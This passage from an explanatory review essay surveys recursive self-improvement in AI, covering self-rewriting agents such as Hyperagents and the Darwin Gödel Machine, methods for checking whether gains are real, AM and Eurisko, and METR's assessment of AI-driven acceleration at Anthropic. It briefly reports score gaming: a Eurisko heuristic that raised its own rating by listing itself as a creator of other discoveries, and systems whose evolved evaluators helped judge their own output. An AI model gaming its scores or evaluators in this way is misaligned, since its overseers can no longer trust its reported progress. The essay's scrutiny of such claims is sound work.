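| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, while only one of the ten runs without one did. The first and third rows are a swap test, because the old and new meta agents start from the same task agent and have the same number of iterations. This test is the paper's best evidence that the system became better at making improvements. Only the number of iterations is matched, though, and an evolved agent may use more computation in each one.

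The starting task agent again scored 0.0 because of its output format, so part of the 0.62 comes from fixing the format. Another run shows how much the skill adds to an agent that already works. It started with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark, and a transferred meta agent raised its test score from 0.670 to 0.700 over 200 iterations. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions. These gains are useful, but far smaller than the gain from a broken starting agent.

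### What the meta agents learned

The evolved meta agents had added ordinary project management tools. One read the latest evaluation files and calculated a success rate before changing anything. Another compared the average of the last five scores with that of the previous five. A third based the size of its changes on the number of iterations left, attempting major redesigns when there were more than five and mostly fixing bugs when there were two or fewer.

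Some also kept written notes that later versions could consult. One run's notes recorded that version 55 had reached 63% accuracy in paper review but was too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced at 61%. Version 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent attributed this to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the instructions, and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers.

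These habits work for any task with a score, which would explain why they transferred from papers and robots to mathematics. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that nobody told the agents to develop them, but they are standard engineering practice, and the language model's training data probably described them many times. The starting meta agent had only a one-sentence instruction, and a competent engineer could have told it to check the results and keep notes. The large gap between the first meta agent and the evolved ones partly reflects how little the first one was told.

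### Do the gains compound?

A transferable skill could give each new project a fixed head start, or it could help the system develop even better skills, so that its lead keeps growing. To test whether the lead grows, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents continue to edit themselves during 200 iterations of the grading task. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that began from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant.

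The transferred hyperagents improved faster, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. This looks more like an early advantage than compounding improvement. A ceiling on scores may have hidden a larger difference, since even the human-designed grader scored only 0.670 on this test. A better test would repeat the swap test over several generations and check whether each new meta agent's advantage is larger than the previous one's.

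The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they suggest may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring.

### Tests from other groups

The AI company Weco has the most direct evidence on whether a better agent is also better at making improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which a human-designed research agent repeatedly rewrites a simpler one. In an eight-day run, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the simpler agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-designed agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

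The new agent was therefore better at research tasks than the agent that had built it. Srikanth and colleagues then had each of the two try to improve a research agent from the same starting point. This AIDE² comparison was inconclusive because the results were noisy enough to hide a moderate advantage, and the researchers said more runs would have been too expensive.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Hyperagents and three other methods with the model GPT-5.4 on banking tasks and command-line tasks, using two scaffolds. The starting agents already worked, so there was no broken output format to repair. Hyperagents raised the average success rate in all four settings, by 1.8 to 6.6 percentage points.

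Hyperagents gained 4.1 points on average. In the same study, AHE, which improves the scaffold but does not rewrite its own improvement procedure, gained 4.5. Each setting was run only once, so the difference doesn't show that AHE is better, but the results give no sign that an editable improvement procedure helped. In one setting, Hyperagents' final agent solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at 10 tasks that the starting agent had sometimes solved.

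Wang and colleagues also took four groups of existing agents and modified every agent with the same procedure. No group's highest-scoring agent produced the most improved descendants on average. This agrees with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's results.

The researchers then used their findings to redesign how the system selects parents, diagnoses failures, writes changes and accepts them. Their revised method performed best in the study. For now, people who study an improvement procedure carefully can still find improvements that the automated systems missed.

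### Making selection editable

Even systems inspired by Hyperagents often keep the rule for choosing parents fixed. In HADA, which Yu and colleagues built to design optimization algorithms, one agent edits both its own instructions and those of the agent that writes the algorithms. But HADA samples parents by a set rule based on their scores and number of children.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues made this rule editable too. The system started by choosing parents at random, and in all five runs it soon replaced this with a version of a well-known formula called the upper confidence bound:

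$$\text{priority} = \text{score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of children an agent has, $N$ is the total number of children in the archive, and $c$ sets how much the system favours agents with few children. With $N = 20$ and $c = 0.2$, an agent that scores 0.5 and has eight children gets a priority of about 0.62. An agent that scores 0.4 and has no children gets about 0.75, so the system tries it first.

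The median score across papers and robots was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had written. None of the differences was statistically significant. The system could rediscover a good textbook method, but it then added bonuses for diversity, recency and past success, which the researchers think made the rule too complicated and sensitive. Selection rules may also be especially hard to learn because their effects appear only after many generations, so a single run gives little evidence about which rule is better.

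### Making evaluation editable

A system that changes its evaluator no longer has a common measure for comparing its versions. If one code reviewer approves 70% of an agent's work and a stricter replacement approves 55%, the agent will seem to have become worse even though it hasn't changed.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides the search into periods. Within each period, one fixed evaluator scores every agent while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that human maintainers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores earlier agents as needed.

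The researchers compared the Red Queen system with a version of Hyperagents that uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method and keeps its evaluators fixed. Both systems used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. The Red Queen system's best agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, the Hyperagents version's best agent solved 75.0%, and the same model in a simple scaffold solved 68.8%. The evolving reviewer helped even though DeepSWE has its own tests. One likely reason is that 83% of the accepted changes were to code that the reviewer and the coding agent shared, so improving one often improved the other.

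Changing the tasks can also help. In a robot experiment like the one in *Hyperagents*, the Red Queen system put larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path. All five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. Chen and colleagues describe another system, Escher-Loop, whose optimizer agents improve both themselves and the task agents against a benchmark that keeps changing.

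Editable evaluation matters most for work that has no benchmark, such as writing papers and proofs. When the Red Queen system's reviewers guided its paper-writing agents, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, up from 21.8%. But the system's reviewers were still chosen using fixed human judgements, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that relying on these alone may limit how good an evaluator can become. They therefore also reward new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This made the reviewers equally strict with human and machine authors, but it assumes that the previous reviewer was usually wrong to accept those papers.

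The results are also hard to check independently. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the panels that judged the final papers and proofs included the system's own evolved evaluators. Without the system's own grader on the panel, its best proof-writing agent scored 4.03, about the same as a human-designed agent's 4.08.

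## Checking whether the gains are real and whether they continue

A new version of a system may score higher than the old one because it is better, but luck, extra computing power or peculiarities of the test can also raise its score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined how often researchers rule out these other explanations. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22% tested the results of two or more complete runs.

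The table lists seven checks, starting with whether a gain exists, because testing whether it transfers or continues is of little use until that is established.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Score the final agent on held-out tasks | A winner chosen by luck, or fitted to the tasks that selected it |
| Repeat the whole run several times | One fortunate run presented as the normal result |
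| Give every method the same computing budget | A gain that came from spending more |
| Compare with simple methods, such as repeated sampling | Credit given to a complicated search that a simple one would match |
| Rebuild the system without each component | Credit given to a part that contributes nothing |
| Try the result with other models and kinds of task | A fix for one model's or benchmark's quirks |
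| Measure gains and costs over many rounds | A single jump mistaken for continuing improvement |

### How luck picks a winner

Suppose a system produces 80 agents, none better than the others. Each has a true success rate of 30%, and the researchers score each one on 50 tasks. The standard error, or typical random error, of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the best agent will score about 46%. On new tasks it will average 30% again. Using 500 tasks per agent would bring the winning score down to about 35%.

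Although nothing has improved here, a graph of the best score so far would start at 30% on average and rise to about 40% after ten agents, 44% after 40 and 46% after 80. We would expect the same shape from a system that improves quickly and then slows down.

Real agents do differ, so the best scorer is usually better than average. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how much of its advantage is real. In the simplest case, with independent errors, the expected share is

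$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the agents' true success rates and $e$ is the standard error of their scores. If the true rates in the example varied around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 37% of the winner's apparent advantage would be real. The winner would score about 50% on the selection tasks and about 37% on new ones. Selection would have found a better agent, but the reported gain would be nearly three times too large.

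Hu and Tang tested this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. When the loop used 16 test items to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 items, the score on those items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. After the first rewrite, most proposed changes made the model worse.

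Stricter rules for accepting changes improved individual decisions, but over whole runs they did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items worked better as a way to measure progress. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred items. These loops edited only instructions, so agents that rewrite code may behave differently.

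Similar shrinkage appears in the two best-known self-rewriting systems. Zhang and colleagues selected the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents using 50 tasks from the Polyglot coding benchmark, then tested the best one on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did the same with Hyperagents and reported medians over five runs.

| System | Start, 50 tasks | Best, 50 tasks | Gain | Start, full | Best, full | Gain |
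|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Hyperagents | 14.0% | 34.0% | 20.0 | 8.4% | 26.7% | 18.3 |

Both best scores were 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks, but probably for different reasons. The Hyperagents starting agent, which wasn't selected for its score, also scored 5.6 points lower, so the 50 tasks may simply have been easier for that system. Its gain shrank by only 1.7 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the system's gain shrank by 7.5 points, which looks more like an effect of choosing the best agent by its score. Both best agents still scored at least twice as high as their starting agents on the full benchmark, a difference far too large for luck to explain.

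### One run is not enough

A held-out test shows whether one particular agent is better, but not whether the same procedure would produce a good agent next time. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated runs of agents that improve by writing notes for themselves as they work through a series of web-browsing tasks. Results varied more with the notes than without them in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with them. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. The pattern also makes sense, because an early mistake can enter the notes and affect every later task.

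The order of the tasks mattered even more. In the benchmark's usual order, which puts easier tasks first, one note-writing method raised the average score by 1.5 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the score by 4.5 points. Some notes recommended programming interfaces that the agents could not call because they could only use a browser. Giving the note-writer better information about the environment and tasks recovered 31% of the loss.

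Researchers can also repeat the same tests on an unchanged system to see how much apparent improvement comes from the measurement itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice, taking one answer to each problem each time. On the second run, the model solved six problems it had previously got wrong and failed nine it had previously solved. Much of this variation came from the way servers process several requests together.

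This control is needed even for problems that a model seems unable to solve. The untrained model failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts at each, then solved seven of them at least once in another 128 attempts. A researcher who had trained it between the two tests might have reported seven new abilities. With better controls, Xu and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems the original model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved results on zero to two. This supports the view that self-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, at least for this small model.

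### What the same budget could have bought

Researchers often compare two search methods by letting each propose the same number of programs, but the methods can use very different amounts of computation per program. An evolutionary search has long prompts because each one includes earlier programs. Repeated sampling gives the model only the task and keeps the best of many independent solutions.

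Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in 600 runs on five optimisation tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. Ten million tokens would therefore allow about 370 proposals at 27,000 tokens each, or 2,000 samples at 5,000.

With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, including one in which sampling did slightly better. The other three, where evolution did 23% to 28% better, all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Repeated refinement seems to help on this problem. The researchers also discarded an apparent fivefold gain after finding that the program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

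The remaining margins may understate what evolution can do, because at the largest budget compared, sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still getting better. A method that looks no better after a day could be well ahead after a month.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a budget of $20 per problem. One of their simple methods shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine mathematical problems. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the count could change with repeated runs, but they found no sign that its more elaborate search gave it a large advantage.

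They also found that changing the problem helped more than changing the search. On one problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve and the other methods had all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of solutions, and all the methods they ran reached 0.3482. People's choice of what the programs could search had limited the results, and people had to change that choice to get past the limit. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* reports that, on mathematical tasks, tuning the numerical settings of a program from the middle of a run often matches the best result of the whole run.

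The mathematical discoveries are still valid, but a good result is weak evidence that the particular search method that found it is effective.

### When rewriting the scaffold helps

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to self-rewriting agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave three models five rounds to improve their scaffold for 89 command-line tasks, and compared this with letting them attempt each task five times using the original scaffold.

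Without access to the tests, the original scaffold averaged 68.2%, the rewritten one averaged 67.4%, and repeated attempts from which the model chose its own best answer averaged 72.3%. When the methods could use the tests to recognise a correct attempt, repeated attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks and five rounds with changing scaffolds solved 79.0%. The researchers then rewrote scaffolds using one group of tasks and tested them on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting, though a test of this size could miss a gain of a few points.

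Games gave the opposite result. In the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3, agents receive detailed feedback as they play. With equal budgets, letting each model rewrite its own scaffold during each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The starting scaffold was already well designed, so the agents were not just repairing an obvious defect.

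Here the researchers also tested Claude when it could change only its memory. It scored 59.3, so the ability to write new tools and instructions accounted for the other 18.2 points. Without this test, one might have attributed the whole gain to tool-writing, or concluded that keeping notes was enough.

The results probably differ because a shell and a short prompt already let the models solve most of the command-line tasks they could solve. In an unfamiliar game, a tool that compares successive screens can reveal something the model would otherwise miss. But these scaffolds adapted to individual games, and the study didn't test whether a scaffold developed for one game would help in the next.

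A transfer test would show whether a gain holds outside the setting that produced it. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why this test is needed. Its changes carried over well to new models on one of two coding benchmarks, but barely at all on the other. A gain that doesn't transfer can still be useful for the original job, but it isn't evidence that the system has gained new kinds of ability.

### Telling steady, slowing and accelerating gains apart

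Once a gain has passed these checks, the next step is to test whether it continues. Suppose three systems each improve from 20% to 36% on the same held-out tasks over four rounds.

| Round | Steady gain | Slowing gain | Accelerating gain | Cost of the accelerating round | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 7 points | 2 points | $1,000 | $500 |
| 2 | 4 points | 4 points | 3 points | $2,000 | $667 |
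| 3 | 4 points | 3 points | 4 points | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 4 points | 2 points | 7 points | $8,000 | $1,143 |

The first and last scores alone can't distinguish these systems, so researchers need held-out scores from every round. They also need the costs, because gains can grow or shrink with spending. The third system's gains grow, but each point costs more than twice as much by the end. Its progress is speeding up because spending is rising, and it will slow down if the budget stops growing. The second system's gains shrink, but its cost per point could be constant if its rounds got cheaper at the same rate. For the same reason, Sunehag judges self-improvement by the work each further gain takes, not by how quickly the gains arrive.

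Gains often shrink because fewer failures remain, but that doesn't explain the slowing example, where the share of remaining failures that the system eliminates falls from 9% in the first round to 3% in the last. With 500 tasks, each score also has a standard error of about two points, so a single run could not reliably distinguish a gain of two points from one of four.

To support a claim that improvement compounds, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* requires repeated swap tests in which the newer procedure's advantage keeps growing, and an account of the total resources used. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a few generations of better improvement procedures don't imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on how long each generation takes and what resources are available.

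### Why AM and Eurisko ran out

The problem of early success followed by a stall dates back to the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, or AM. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts and a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb). Some heuristics generated new concepts by changing old ones, and others identified which were interesting. AM rediscovered the natural numbers and the primes and arrived at several well-known conjectures. Then its discoveries became less interesting, because its heuristics suited the simple concepts it had started with and it had no good way to produce new heuristics for the concepts it had reached.

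Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its heuristics as well. According to Ren and colleagues, it represented them as objects in the programming language Lisp, so it could generate, modify and test them much as AM had done with mathematical concepts. Each heuristic had separate entries for when it applied, what it did and how useful it had been. If a heuristic often applied but seldom helped, another heuristic could make a copy with a narrower condition and test whether the copy did better.

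Eurisko's best-known success was designing fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat regularly reviewed its results and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. He also caught faults in the program's scoring. One heuristic had gained a high rating by adding its name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries.

In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown published an explanation of why the two programs had appeared to work. They concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp. Elementary mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to the code often produces another meaningful concept. For example, one definition says that two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists match. Deleting the comparison of first items turns this into a test of whether two lists have the same length,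 which is a step towards the idea of number.

This advantage faded as AM's concepts became more complicated. Their definitions grew longer, and a small change was more likely to produce nonsense. AM's heuristics were harder to change from the start because they were long pieces of code. Eurisko's separate entries were meant to make small changes meaningful again. Lenat and Brown argued that a program would have to keep adapting its representation in this way as it moved into new areas.

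Language models have made this obstacle much smaller. A model can make a sensible change to a long program that fits the program's purpose, so the search no longer depends on short definitions. But AM is still a useful warning, because people could have mistaken its early discoveries for evidence of a general ability to discover. Much of its apparent power came from a starting representation that Lenat had chosen, just as the better bound in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment came from people reformulating the problem.

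### What longer runs have found

Some recent systems keep improving when they run for longer. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models improved agent scaffolds with budgets of 24, 36 and 48 hours. Both models' overall scores rose with each increase in budget. On a separate measure of progress during the run, one model improved steadily, while the other climbed sharply up to 36 hours and then levelled off. Three budgets are too few to predict what would happen after a week.

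A plateau also doesn't always mean that a system has reached its limit. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that can revise how it organises its own search. Its best result on the Heilbronn problem stood for 35 attempts, until the agent began setting the computing time for each new attempt according to what the parent solution had used. Another record stood for 41 attempts, until the agent began showing its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. The timing suggests that the revisions helped, although a search can also escape a plateau by chance. Researchers could test this by copying the system during the plateau, then running one copy with the revision and one without.

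*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that gains level off when the set of changes a system can reach is fixed, but need not level off when the scaffold keeps expanding that set. As a practical example of this limit, it cites a coding loop that ran for 17 hours and used a billion tokens with a fixed scaffold. It is hard to verify in advance that a scaffold will keep expanding the set, because a new tool may expand what a system can do or only help it reach the same limit sooner.

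Some results are clearly negative. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports on a research agent that drew four lessons from 16 earlier runs and added them to its instructions. Its score on development tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, but both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out tasks, and the system's acceptance test rejected the change. That was the right decision on the evidence, though the held-out tasks couldn't have shown an improvement because the old version already had a perfect score. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers say it is an open question whether their system would have kept improving beyond 80 iterations.

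In September 2026, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues reviewed the field in a survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the same title as the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu. They found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But they write that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They identify the central constraints as the quality of feedback, how updates affect one another, and independent validation. I think this is a fair reading, but it partly reflects the limits of the experiments, few of which have been long enough, or repeated often enough, to detect acceleration.

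## Whether better software leads to better models

Once a scaffold makes full use of its frozen model, the system needs better weights to keep improving. A model could train itself, which researchers have tried with small models. Agents could also help engineers train the next model, which AI companies now have them do on a large scale.

### Models that write their own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write the text that it then trained on. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and must later answer questions about it without seeing it. It first writes a list of things that follow from the passage, which the researchers call a self-edit. It then trains on the self-edit:

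$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta,\ SE)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $SE$ is the self-edit, $\mathrm{SFT}$ is an ordinary training step on example text, and $\theta'$ is the updated weights.

The updated model then answers the questions. The researchers repeat this with several self-edits, see which update helps most, and train the model to write more self-edits like that one. The model therefore learns a passage in the inner loop and learns to write better training material for itself in the outer loop.

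The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly after training on the passages directly and 47.0% after training on its self-edits. Self-edits also worked better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

In a second experiment, a model with one billion parameters had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Its self-edits specified how to create more examples, such as by rotating or reflecting the originals, and how strongly to train on them. The researchers tested five self-edits on each of only eight puzzles, all picked to be solvable by the model with a good update. After the outer loop, 29 of the 40 updates (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with eight (20%) before it. The model solved none of the puzzles without an update. A configuration designed by people still did better than the self-edits.

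The rise from 20% to 72.5% is evidence that the model got better at improving itself, because it could update its weights in both cases. But the same network writes the self-edits and learns from them, so it may also have become easier to teach. Zweiger and colleagues mention a version with separate teacher and student models, which would allow a proper swap test.

Updating a model's weights can also make it lose older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Editing a scaffold usually avoids this problem because a new tool can be added in its own file without changing the others, while a training step changes weights that also store older knowledge. When Zweiger and colleagues had their model learn a series of passages one after another, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. The model didn't collapse, but a system that has to improve for hundreds of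 rounds would need a way to prevent this loss.

The outer loop also needs questions with known answers, and the model can't change the training method. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. But both that study and the original restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

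### Agents that work on training

AI companies mostly improve their models by training new ones, and agents can now do much of the work involved. An agent can change the training code, train a small model, and check whether it learned faster. This work suits agents because each experiment provides the outside evidence that Zenil and colleagues ask for. Training time and the model's error rate on unseen text don't depend on the agent's own judgment.

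Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The agents have become much better at this task, but real training won't speed up nearly as much. Engineers have already optimised the code they use every day, and each piece accounts for only part of the total training time, which is why AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.

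Faster training code also doesn't make the research process more efficient. Srikanth and colleagues argue that most research agents improve what they produce but not how efficiently they produce it. Further progress then takes more and more effort as the research gets harder.

The amount of code engineers produce is a more direct measure of how research has changed, though a crude one. Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, with Claude writing most of it and people directing and reviewing. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful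 as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important question is whether models are improving faster, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to answer it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay METR.

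The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

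METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, then on a simple reading AI would account for about seven of the nine extra points. If the true multiple is 1.4, the score would rise by 14 points a year, and AI would account for only about three of the four extra points.

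A change in training methods might also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. But those models first appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone would not explain why progress sped up again after October 2025. METR does think causes other than AI influenced the start of the acceleration.

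Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

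The published figures therefore support a real but imprecisely measured acceleration at Anthropic. The 80% figure matters most for self-improvement, and it rests largely on METR's judgement. I give that judgement some weight because METR saw the data and disclosed awkward facts, including that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

### How much people still do

According to METR's assessment, AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". People at Anthropic still choose what to research, direct agents and review their work.

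The assessment describes a feedback loop in a research organisation, in which better models help the company's researchers produce better models sooner. The company as a whole looks like a system getting better at improving itself, but most of the evidence needed to say the same of the AI alone is missing, because we don't know how fast progress would be without the people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, and that any claim of autonomy has to specify where people are involved and how much they do.

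Removing people may also be harder than the benchmark scores suggest, since agents do best on work that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

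Code can also pass its tests without being good enough to merge. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. An automated loop that accepted all passing code would build on many changes an experienced engineer would have sent back.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Even a loop with no people in it might slow down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study when it would keep speeding up. Parker Whitfill, one of the paper's authors, and Tom Cunningham had introduced the work in July. They start from a standard economic model of research:

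$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the quality of the software used to train models. If it doubles, developers can reach the same performance with half as much computing. $L$ is the amount of research effort, and the exponent $\lambda$ measures how much more effort speeds up discovery. With $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as much effort only doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

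If the number of researchers stays the same and $\beta$ is positive, the growth rate of $A$ falls over time. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so in the simplest case $L$ rises in proportion to $A$. Replacing $L$ with $A$ and dividing by $A$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Better software then speeds up further progress only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. In the table, the first doubling of $A$ takes a year by assumption.

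| $\lambda-\beta$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and $A$ becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No real system can do that, so something outside the model would have to slow the growth. In the last row, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. This loop fails the test for acceleration, but the software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 20 years without any more chips.

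We can estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from past research. When software improves at a steady rate, the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software quality. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

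The published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, including growth of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, and two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and tenfold. With research effort tripling each year, these give ratios of about 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how much they spend on each part of it.

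AI does only some of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a fuller condition:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI helps with only a small part of research, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is small and the loop is weak, even if the other values are favorable.

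One study uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that acceleration in AI progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which is too low to sustain acceleration, but the study also finds that the effect has been getting stronger. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

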